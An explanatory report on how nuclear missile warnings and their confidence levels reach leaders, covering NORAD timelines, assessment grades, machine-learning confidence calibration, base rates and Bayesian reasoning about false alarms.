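# Communicating machine confidence and uncertainty to nuclear decision-makers

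## How a missile warning and its confidence level reach a leader

Nuclear early warning means detecting missile launches and judging within minutes whether they amount to an attack. An early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that do this. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger system through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) compares NC3 to a nervous system that connects the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers of the US nuclear force.

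A warning reports how many missiles are coming, where they were launched, where they are headed, and when they will arrive. It also includes some indication of confidence that the reported event is real. Sensors and software produce that indication in one form, and officers convert it into another. A president who seldom deals with such phrases then has minutes to decide how much to trust it.

The public record is patchy and mostly concerns the United States. The main official document is Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for nuclear forces, issued in September 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026) quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that newer rules may have replaced parts of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (1980) published an investigation of false alerts,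 and serving officers wrote openly about the warning system in the mid-1980s. Public knowledge of the last few minutes, when the president decides, comes largely from reconstructions by outside specialists.

### From launch to assessment

The first sign of a missile launch is the heat of the rocket's exhaust. Infrared satellites more than 22,000 miles up detect it and alert the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America (DeGering, 2016, *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*).

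*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives a detailed public account of the minutes that follow, though it is now four decades old. It divides a missile's flight into segments and estimates the length of each. Within about 30 seconds of launch, a "quick look" report flags something that could be a missile. A minute and a half later, a fuller report gives the probable launch point and direction. The computers take another half minute to label the event a threat or no threat, and the crews then wait for data from a second kind of sensor.

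They wait because of a practice called dual phenomenology, in which the warning commands seek confirmation from two kinds of sensor based on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. A solar reflection can fool a heat sensor, but it doesn't show up on radar. The radars are in Alaska, Greenland, England, California, Massachusetts and North Dakota, and they cannot detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. Marsh allows three to seven minutes for this step. An Air Force lieutenant colonel wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) that nothing significant happens until another source verifies what the satellites detected, unless a single source supplies early and substantial evidence.

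People check a machine's missile warning before NORAD's commander assesses it. In 1985, one team in NORAD's bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado called the sensor sites to ask whether the sensors had really detected what the screens showed. Another team compared the object with the 4,000 or more already in space, a third reported solar activity, and an intelligence cell added what it knew, such as that a foreign test was due. The commander weighs this information and makes the official assessment, which goes to the president and the Canadian prime minister. According to Marsh, the commander has about 30 seconds to do this.

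The thesis sets aside the last three to six minutes before impact for carrying out a launch order. That leaves 24 to 27 minutes of a land-based missile's 30-minute flight, or 6 to 9 minutes of a submarine-launched missile's 12-minute flight.

| Event (minutes after launch) | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-look report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report of launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
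| Computer label: threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Radar confirmation | 5.5–9.5 | 5.5–9.5 |
| NORAD commander's assessment | 6–10 | 6–10 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 24–27 | 6–9 |
| Impact | 30 | 12 |
| **Minutes left for the president** | **14–21** | **0–3** |

A submarine missile can therefore use up all the time allotted to the president while the commands wait for radar to detect it. Elsewhere in the thesis, Marsh estimates that radar detects a submarine missile two to five minutes after launch, which would leave the president somewhat more time. These are one officer's working estimates, and sensors have improved since. NZ Herald quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and later a Princeton specialist, as expecting satellites to detect a North Korean launch within one minute and radars in Alaska to follow within a few minutes.

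### The conference calls and the briefing

The assessment passes up through a series of conference calls. As Marsh describes them, any of four command posts can open a missile display conference when it sees a possible launch, and they do so routinely. If the ground stations confirm the display, NORAD's commander ends that call and convenes a threat assessment conference, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and allows protective steps such as preparing bombers for take-off. The president joins only at the missile attack conference. Nobody had called one by 1985, and Hayes counts only six threat assessment conferences in Marsh's figures. The names have apparently changed, since the 2011 instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences.

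Most information about the president's role comes from outside accounts. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the options and their consequences. In some high-threat situations, the briefing may be as short as 30 seconds, after which the president has six minutes or less to decide. Checking the president's identity code takes seconds, and sending the order takes a couple of minutes. As many as 400 silo-based missiles could be in the air within five minutes of the decision.

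Estimates of how long a president would have to decide vary. The Japan Times (2017) reports Blair's figure as at most 10 minutes, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best. Marsh's estimate of 14 to 21 minutes is much longer, but it includes everything after NORAD's assessment, from reaching the president and assembling the call to the briefing and the decision. Congress ordered a study of ways to lengthen the decision time, which Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried out for the Institute for Defense Analyses in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

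The deadline depends on policy as well as flight time. It applies only if the president wants to keep the option of launching silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, known as launch under attack. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, points out that US policy also allows a president to ride out an attack and answer with the forces that survive. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) argues for a middle option, "decide under attack", in which the president would order a strike for a later hour and could cancel it if the warning proved false. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt this, because it raises problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies. Blair worries that the choice has already been made in practice, since exercises still press the president for an immediate answer.

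Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president with only the head of STRATCOM to ask what a phrase like "high confidence" meant.

### What the assessment level tells a president

That phrase is an assessment level, a warning command's graded judgement of whether an attack is real. Published accounts differ on the grades. Marsh mentions only high and low. Falcone and colleagues write that a finding of "medium or high confidence" is what alerts the White House, so there must be at least one grade below medium. A three-grade scale of no, medium and high would fit their account, as would a four-grade scale that adds low. Hayes's extracts from the 2011 instruction include no such scale, only a reference to events "assessed as YES".

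In Marsh's account, NORAD's commander reports high confidence, the top grade, when more than one type of sensor has confirmed the threat. The grade thus records corroboration and has no percentage attached, though a listener could easily assume one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the operator of one of the Pave Paws radars that guard the American coasts also passes on his or her personal confidence that the report is valid.

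High confidence that an attack is real does not guarantee an accurate estimate of its size. Marsh warns that four or five missiles sometimes look like 30, especially when there is debris. If a satellite and a radar place the same launch in different spots, the screen may show two launches.

STRATCOM's instruction does tie its labels for sensor coverage to numbers. Green means that a system covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow means 25 to 74.9 percent, and red means less than 25 percent. Hayes reports no similar thresholds for confidence in an attack.

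### Strategic and theater warning

The instruction sets different standards for different recipients because a crew that demands more evidence before reporting will raise fewer false alarms, but will also report later and risk missing more real launches. STRATCOM divides warning into detection (picking out a launch from background noise), discrimination (deciding whether it threatens US interests) and notification (telling the command centers). It acknowledges that the rate of anomalous reports can be adjusted at each stage, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

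Strategic warning goes to national leaders who may respond with nuclear weapons. STRATCOM sees little room for error in this warning and requires it to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". (Specialists usually use "strategic warning" to mean signs that appear days or more before a war. One of Hayes's reviewers noticed that STRATCOM's instruction conflates the two senses.) The U.S. Space Force (2022) still tasks its warning units with providing reliable, unambiguous information.

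Theater warning serves forces in a region, within range of missiles that arrive much sooner. Regional commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, in which they get reports as fast as possible and accept a higher likelihood of false ones. Troops lose only a little time if they take shelter unnecessarily, and a carefully verified report is no use to them after the missile has landed. An outsider would probably misread "assured" as meaning the more certain kind of warning.

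The theater and strategic warning systems share a control station in Colorado, which receives data from the same infrared satellites for both but releases their reports over separate networks. One launch can therefore produce a quick theater report held to a loose standard and a slower strategic report held to a strict one. In peacetime, a theater operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but the site commander may reduce this safeguard to one action in a crisis.

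Hayes objects to the demand for unambiguous warning. He argues that real information usually arrives degraded, and that a system designed on any other assumption is "likely often misleading if not delusional". There is some historical support for his view, since a test disk in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 both caused American screens to show false attacks. "Unambiguous" is a sensible threshold for passing a report upward, but it works less well as a description of what the leader receives, because it leaves no obvious place to say how much doubt remains.

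### Other nuclear states

Far less is public about other countries' procedures. Britain and Canada share part of the American system. The 2011 instruction lists the Canadian government and a British space operations center among the recipients of warning, and the radar at Fylingdales in England has long sent data to both NORAD and the Royal Air Force.

Outsiders can estimate how much warning time Russian leaders would have, but not how the warning would be worded. Postol (2022) calculates that radar would give them seven to eight minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles, and that overall they have a quarter to a third of the warning time American leaders have. The estimate rests on an analysis of Russian satellites and the limits of what they can detect. If the estimate is roughly right, a Russian president would have even less time than an American one to ask what a stated level of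 confidence means.

There is even less evidence about China. The Wikipedia article *Launch on warning* cites reports from the early 2020s that some Chinese forces had moved toward a launch-on-warning posture, which would give Chinese leaders a similar problem. Hayes finds no shared vocabulary for early warning between the United States and its nuclear-armed adversaries. He published his analysis partly because he hoped other nuclear states would begin to release their own procedures.

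### Three meanings of "confidence"

The word "confidence" has several meanings in these accounts. Suppose a satellite detects heat plumes over a missile field, and before any radar has had time to confirm them, an officer puts the chance that an attack is under way at 40 percent. This figure is a probability, the chance from 0 to 100 percent that a statement is true.

The officer adds that the figure is based on one sensor and could change widely in the next few minutes. This remark is about analytic confidence, which is how solid the evidence behind a probability is. The probability and the analytic confidence can change independently. Five minutes later the radars confirm that the missiles exist, but their course fits a test as well as an attack. The officer may still say 40 percent, but with much stronger evidence for that figure.

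The software that processed the satellite image has given its label "ballistic missile" a confidence score of 0.97. A confidence score is the number a machine attaches to its own output. This one applies only to the label, not to whether the missile is part of an attack. The score may not be calibrated, meaning it may not match how often such labels are right, and it may not account for how rare attacks are (the base rate).

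As Marsh explains it, NORAD's "high confidence" is closest to analytic confidence, because it depends on how many kinds of sensor agree. A president who hears it as "almost certainly an attack" is interpreting it as a probability. If an officer says "high confidence" because a screen shows 0.97, the listener cannot tell that the phrase is based on a machine's score rather than on agreement between sensors.

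Whatever its subject, the message can take one of four forms. It can use words ("an attack is likely"), a number ("70 percent"), or a range ("between 40 and 85 percent") that shows how far the estimate might move. Or the system can abstain and report that it lacks the evidence or competence to make a judgement.

### Machine learning in missile warning

How much the strategic warning chain already uses machine learning is not public. Hayes assumes that some AI applications supplement the system but gives no details. Dumbacher reports that most upgrades in the current modernization of US nuclear weapons replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. The likely exceptions include early warning, nuclear planning and the integration of intelligence data.

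In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, invited bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes software that would merge radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. According to the solicitation, existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, a problem much like the one Marsh described in 1985. In the related field of missile defense, Northrop Grumman has teamed up with the AI firm Camgian, and BAE with Scale AI.

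The solicitation also calls for "confidence-scored alerts". These would feed workflows in which an analyst takes part in each step, workflows that a person supervises, and workflows that run automatically. In an automated workflow, the score could trigger the next step before anyone had read it. Bidders must show gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but Peck mentions no requirement that the scores match how often the alerts prove true. The project is still a request for products, and nothing in Peck's account places it in the chain that ends with NORAD's assessment, but it does show that the Pentagon expects machine judgements to come with confidence scores.

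Falcone and colleagues explain why such scores would be hard to trust. Missile launches are infrequent, so developers must train their models largely on simulations, which depend on intelligence about foreign missiles that may be wrong. A model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one, and developers would have few real events to check it against. Operators also come to trust a system that correctly reports "no attack" day after day, though that record is little evidence of how it would perform when it reports an attack. The article opens with a fictional sergeant who has less than two minutes to evaluate an alarm and, since the latest upgrade, no access to the raw data behind it.

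US policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in 2024. Dumbacher, who worked on the details of that commitment in government, sees the main danger from AI in inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system. A pledge about who decides does not address that danger or specify how a machine's uncertainty must be shown to the person deciding. A screen that showed a president only "attack, 99 percent" would comply with it.

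## From sensor data to a probability of attack

To turn a sensor reading into a probability of attack, software must first label the reading and give the label a confidence score. A person or another program must then combine the label with the base rate, the probability of an attack before the reading arrived. Skipping the second step can cause a very large error.

### How software produces a confidence score

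A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. In missile warning, the input might be a patch of infrared image and the categories "ballistic missile", "space launch" and "solar reflection". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and give each category a raw number. A standard formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into fractions that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total. If the raw numbers are 5, 1 and 0.5, "ballistic missile" gets 148.4 out of 152.8, a confidence score of 0.97.

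A score of 0.97 looks like a probability, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that labels with that score are right 97 percent of the time. Training rewards the network for giving the correct category a high score, and a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can keep improving its training result by making its raw numbers larger. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as they made fewer mistakes.

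Language models can also produce a confidence figure by writing a percentage when a user asks for one, just as they write the rest of an answer. In 2026 the Pentagon asked for software that merges sensor data with written intelligence reports. Such software would probably include a language model, so both kinds of score matter here.

### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, a tester groups cases with known outcomes by stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that proved correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues did this for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). The model listed open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to solve. It gave a probability for each, then attempted them all. The team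 removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear answer, which left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

This is a reliability table. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses it into one number by averaging the gaps between the last two columns, with each band weighted by its number of cases:

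ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share correct in band b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in the band and N is the total. The lowest band has a gap of 0.477 and holds 42 of the 87 problems, so it contributes 0.23. The five bands together give 0.513, so the stated chances were off by about 51 percentage points on average. Those chances implied that the model would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine.

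The numbers were still somewhat useful for ranking. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. A warning crew could use scores like these to decide which of several alerts to examine first. But the scores would not help a leader who needs to know whether the chance of attack is 10 percent or 80 percent.

ECE can hide large errors in predictions of rare events. A warning system might process a million readings, correctly score nearly all of them at about zero, and raise 101 alarms at 0.97, of which only one is real. The alarms are overconfident by about 96 percentage points, but they make up only one reading in 10,000, so the system's ECE is about 0.0001, which looks almost perfect. A buyer who wants to know whether to believe an alarm has to ask for the table and check its top band, which held only one problem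 in the mathematics test.

### How well calibrated current models are

Recent tests show that calibration differs widely between models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025. Their confidence averaged 88 percent and their accuracy 79 percent. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists had already found in people.

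One of their tests isolates the effect of difficulty. The models received a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then guessed the age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. US life tables give the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated chance was 34 percent, while the true chance was under 10 percent. Across the whole test, models marketed for reasoning were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

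ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed blindly among four options and always said "25 percent" would score 0.1875. The models scored between 0.103 and 0.367, and five of them did worse than the blind guesser. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The paper stresses that its most accurate model was not its best calibrated, but the top two Brier scores are the same to three decimal places, so that comparison proves little. It is more telling that the worst score went to one of Google's newer models, which did worse than models from the company's previous generation.

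*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that when six models judged authors' ages, the stated confidence of five either did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones or was higher for wrong ones. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high figure was a better indication of which model was answering than of whether the answer was right. The paper cites work by Xie and colleagues that attributes the problem to the training method. Models that learn by imitating examples tend to stay calibrated, while training that rewards preferred answers pushes them toward overconfidence.

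None of these tests used missile data, but they show that a capable model's confidence may not be even roughly right. The mathematics result came from the newest model in the group and suggests that the problem persists on hard tasks.

### Correcting the scores, and where the correction fails

Engineers can correct a classifier that is consistently overconfident. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides every raw number by a constant T before applying softmax, as *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) explains. With T = 2, the raw numbers 5, 1 and 0.5 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the score for "ballistic missile" falls from 0.97 to 0.81. The top category does not change, so neither does accuracy, as Minderer and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Engineers choose the T that best fits labelled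 examples kept out of training. Guo and colleagues found that this simple method often worked better than more complicated ones.

Temperature scaling works as long as new inputs resemble the examples used to fit it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on images with added cloud. On these images, one group of models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. The engineers had fitted the temperature, T, to clean images, which held no information about the effect of cloud. Combining several classifiers helped somewhat. Replacing the last stage of the network with a statistical method called a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

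Newer image models seem to stay better calibrated when their inputs change. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), they tend to be underconfident on familiar images and well calibrated or slightly overconfident on unfamiliar ones, whereas older models become much more overconfident on unfamiliar images. Part of this improvement may come from two errors cancelling out, because the newer models' confidence scores start too low and their accuracy on unfamiliar images falls toward those scores. A bigger change in the images could push accuracy well below the scores.

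Military data can change more than weather data. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, point out that a military operation changes quickly, leaves little time to label new data, and involves adversaries who may manipulate what the sensors detect. They conclude that nobody can guarantee how a system will perform on data unlike its training data. In one of their examples, a classifier has learned to identify enemy vehicles partly by their camouflage, and the enemy introduces a new pattern. The unfamiliar missiles that worry Falcone and colleagues would pose the same problem. Softmax scores must sum to 1 across the categories the classifier already has, so the wrong category could score 0.97 unless the designers had added a way to refuse to classify.

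### Why nobody can check calibration on real attacks

To test whether "80 percent chance of attack" is right 80 percent of the time, we would need many warnings with that figure, most of which had turned out to be nuclear attacks, and no such cases exist. *What Are the Odds* (2013) makes the same point about the probability of nuclear war, calling classical statistics "woefully inadequate" for estimating it.

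Other parts of NC3 are easier to test. STRATCOM quantifies the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry out every step (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*). It can send practice orders as often as it likes. It can also watch test launches to see whether its sensors detect missiles, but it cannot stage a real enemy attack.

False alarms are easier to study because every ordinary day provides a case without an attack, but showing that they are rare takes many days. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n tests without an error is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent confidence standard rules out any error rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests with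 no errors, or 82 years at one test a day. If one error occurs, it takes about 47,000 tests.

The tests also have to represent the conditions in which the system will matter. Data from 30,000 quiet days reveal little about how the system will perform when an adversary is jamming radars and moving missiles out of their bases. Simulations can easily supply 30,000 cases, but these can be no more realistic than the intelligence used to build them.

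### From an alarm to a probability of attack

Even a perfectly calibrated label leaves the question of how likely an attack is. Bayes' rule answers it, and its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the alarm = likelihood ratio × odds before the alarm

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if there is an attack than if there is none. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, Edwards (1966) proposed this method to the US Air Force, with missile warning as an example.

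Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in a million. A sensor raises an alarm on 99 percent of days with an attack and on 1 in 10,000 days without one. These numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

1. The odds before the alarm are about 0.000001.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900.
3. The odds after the alarm are 9,900 × 0.000001 = 0.0099.
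4. The probability of attack is 0.0099 / 1.0099, or about 1 percent.

Counting days gives the same answer. A million days would contain about one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only one alarm in 101 would be real, even though the sensor gives the correct result on 99.99 percent of days without an attack.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) derives the general condition under which alarms lose their value in systems that search a large population for a few targets. The loss begins when the expected number of false alarms approaches the expected number of true ones, and alarms become almost meaningless when false ones far outnumber true ones.

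The base rate can greatly change the probability of attack. In a crisis, the chance of attack might be 1 in 1,000 per day, and the same alarm from the same sensor would then mean a 91 percent probability of attack. But a crisis could also bring more military launches and more interference with the sensors. If false alarms became ten times as common, the probability would fall to about 50 percent.

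The base rate and the false alarm rate must cover the same period. One false alarm in 10,000 days is one every 27 years, while one in 10,000 ten-minute periods is about five a year. An attack rate of 1 in a million per day is about 1 in 2,700 per year, but 1 in a million per ten-minute period is about 5 percent per year. Decision-makers can't interpret "1 in a million" on a screen unless the screen also shows the period.

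A classifier can also contain a base rate that nobody chose. Developers may train it on simulations, half of which show an attack. If the classifier is calibrated on that mixture, a score of 0.97 means odds of about 32 to 1 in favor of an attack. Because the odds in the training data were even, the likelihood ratio is also about 32. If the real base rate is 1 in a million, the same score means the probability of attack is about 0.003 percent.

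### What a second sensor adds

Warning commands look for confirmation from satellites and radar because an alarm from a second sensor can sharply raise the probability of attack. In the peacetime example, suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's. Its likelihood ratio is also 9,900, so the odds of attack rise from 0.0099 to 98, and the probability from 1 percent to 99 percent.

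That jump depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose that when the first sensor raises a false alarm, the second repeats it one time in ten. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9, and the probability of attack after both alarms is about 9 percent. The probability would reach 50 percent only if the second sensor repeated about 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms or fewer. Confirming a rate that low would require about 300 false alarms with no repeats, by the same 3/n rule. At one false alarm every 27 years, collecting that many would take more than 8,000 years.

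Pairing infrared satellites with radar removes some shared causes of error, but not all. A test disk in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 produced false warnings of attack in the computers and communications between the sensors and the officers. A test launch or a satellite launch is a more basic problem, because both sensors would correctly detect a real rocket.

Some connections between signals don't distort the calculation. Edwards gives the example of Russia cancelling army leave and recalling its diplomats from the United States. If these events often occur together only because Russia is preparing for war, each still counts in full as evidence. The calculation goes wrong when something other than the attack links the signals. Edwards thought that analysts could often ignore such links, especially in data from technical sensors such as radars and infrared satellites, but the 9 percent result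 shows how risky that is.

He also argued that the starting probability hardly matters in a military system, because new data will outweigh it within about five minutes. This is true if the data are independent. Two independent alarms give a probability of 99 percent in peacetime and 99.999 percent in a crisis, so the base rate makes little practical difference. With the partly dependent pair, the probabilities are 9 percent and 99 percent. Hundreds of reports from one faulty source will also outweigh the base rate, and lead the system to the wrong conclusion.

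### Is the base rate just guesswork?

Nobody knows the daily chance of a nuclear attack. The 1 in a million above was invented, and a calculation that starts with an invented number may only make a guess look scientific. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) treated probability as a degree of belief, which does not require a record of past attacks. They acknowledged that figures based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy", so they also asked how to handle uncertainty about the probability itself.

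Anyone who estimates the probability of attack from an alarm assumes a base rate, even if they don't state it. A commander who thinks an attack is as likely as not after one alarm from the sensor in the example is assuming a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each day, or nearly 4 percent a year. If the commander writes that number down, colleagues can at least disagree with it.

How much the guess matters depends on the evidence. This table repeats the example with base rates that differ by a factor of 10,000:

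| Daily base rate | One sensor | Second sensor repeats 1 in 10 false alarms | Two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.999% |

If two sensors both raise an alarm and really are independent, people with very different views of the enemy will all conclude that an attack is likely. With an alarm from only one sensor, their estimates could reasonably fall almost anywhere. The objection is therefore right about a single alarm, and an honest report of one would show how the probability of attack changes with the base rate. The objection is much weaker against two independent alarms, though the claim that they are independent also needs evidence.

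### When acting costs less than waiting

A probability does not tell a leader what to do, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability of attack, F the cost of acting when there is no attack, and M the extra cost of failing to act when there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting costs less when

p > F / (F + M)

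If acting on a false alarm is as bad as failing to act on a real attack, the threshold for acting is a 50 percent probability of attack. If acting on a false alarm is 99 times worse, the threshold rises to 99 percent. If it is only a thousandth as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent. Each action has its own threshold. Bombers that take off because of a false alarm can land again, so a 9 percent chance of attack might justify sending them up but would be far below the threshold for launching missiles.

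*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* expresses the rule as a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which must exceed F/M times the odds against an attack to justify acting. If a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad (F = M) and the base rate is 1 in a million, the threshold is about a million. One sensor provides a likelihood ratio of 9,900, which falls short, while two independent sensors together provide 98 million, which exceeds the threshold.

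People disagree about the sizes of M and F at least as much as about the base rate. M is easy to overstate, because launching missiles does not stop the warheads already on their way. It covers only what a leader loses by waiting, chiefly the silo-based missiles. A country whose submarines can still retaliate loses less. F includes the nuclear war that a mistaken launch would probably start. If M and F are counted this way, the threshold for launching should be very high. Supporters of prompt launch would answer that being ready to launch helps deter an attack, a benefit that a calculation about a single alarm leaves out.

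War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review for assuming the threat of a surprise attack without weighing it against the greater risk of a mistaken launch if forces train intensively to launch quickly.

Governments partly set the threshold in advance when they choose a launch policy. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modelled four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack, and launch on warning. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the United States would be unable to respond because its command system had failed or the attack had destroyed part of its forces. Moving away from launch on impact trades one risk against the other. Marsh (1985) concluded that accidental war was not very probable under a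 launch-under-attack policy but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes launch under attack, which requires evidence from both satellites and radar, from launch on warning, which requires evidence from only one of them. Its model assumes that the United States and Russia use the stricter rule in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis, although the paper notes that outsiders disagree about actual practice. In the worked example, a leader would then rely on two independent sensors in peacetime, which together are wrong 1 time in 100, but on one sensor in a crisis, which is wrong about 1 time in 11.

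In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott used NORAD's data to estimate that under launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Such estimates depend heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh had criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm, even though NORAD held many of them in response to ordinary test launches.

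### A test on Pearl Harbor

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies these ideas to a US Navy analyst in the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. Every 12 hours, the modeled analyst updates the probable location and target of the Japanese aircraft carriers, projects their movement forward, and decides whether to warn now or wait.

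The main evidence was the carriers' radio silence. American stations last picked up signals that they attributed to the carriers on November 26. The Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence to mean that the ships were in their home ports. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated how probable silence would be in each area: 0.8 in home waters, 0.8 in the open Pacific out of range of any target, 0.5 near most targets, and 0.2 near China and the Japanese-held islands to the south. The likelihood ratio between home waters and the open Pacific is therefore 1, so silence alone could not show that the carriers had stayed at home.

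The model recommended a warning for Oahu on December 2, although it did not predict the attack. Its starting probabilities, based on documents from the time, were 9.5 percent that the carriers' target was Oahu and 85.5 percent that it was Manila Bay in the Philippines. The probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was too small to show up on the graph on December 2, and was still only 2.5 percent on December 6. Even a tiny probability was enough for a warning because, in the model, the cost of an alert was one hundred-thousandth of the cost of a successful surprise attack.

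That conclusion depends heavily on costs that Blum and Paté-Cornell had to invent. They searched the papers of senior officials and found no comparison between the cost of an attack and the cost of putting the fleet on alert or sending it to sea. They admit basing their numbers on their own sense of history. They also point out that using the model can never show that its base rates are wrong, so if the analyst strongly favors Manila, the results will too.

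The method also suits a naval alert better than a nuclear launch. It assumes that an attack will come eventually, so a warning can be premature but never false. That was reasonable in late 1941, because American officials considered war with Japan inevitable. The method also assumes that an alert is equally burdensome whether or not it is correct. Neither assumption holds for a nuclear launch, where a false warning could cause the war it predicted. The case does support modest, reversible precautions at low probabilities, such as dispersing bombers or moving leaders to safety, provided the other side does not mistake them for preparations to attack.

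### Who should supply the base rate?

Edwards proposed that experts estimate the likelihood ratio of each new piece of information, that a computer multiply the ratios, and that an experienced commander be able to overrule the result if it looked absurd. He wanted the computer to do the multiplication because people do it badly. In one experiment, participants drew colored chips from a bag and judged which color was more common inside. When the evidence justified more than 99.99 percent certainty, they said 80 to 90 percent.

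In a larger simulation of an imaginary world crisis set in 1975, Edwards found his system at least twice as efficient as the next best competitor. The invented crisis had no known right answer, so "efficient" meant reaching the same conclusion from less evidence. A system that counted the same evidence twice would also look efficient by this measure. Edwards limited that problem by choosing largely unrelated reports, which a real warning center cannot do.

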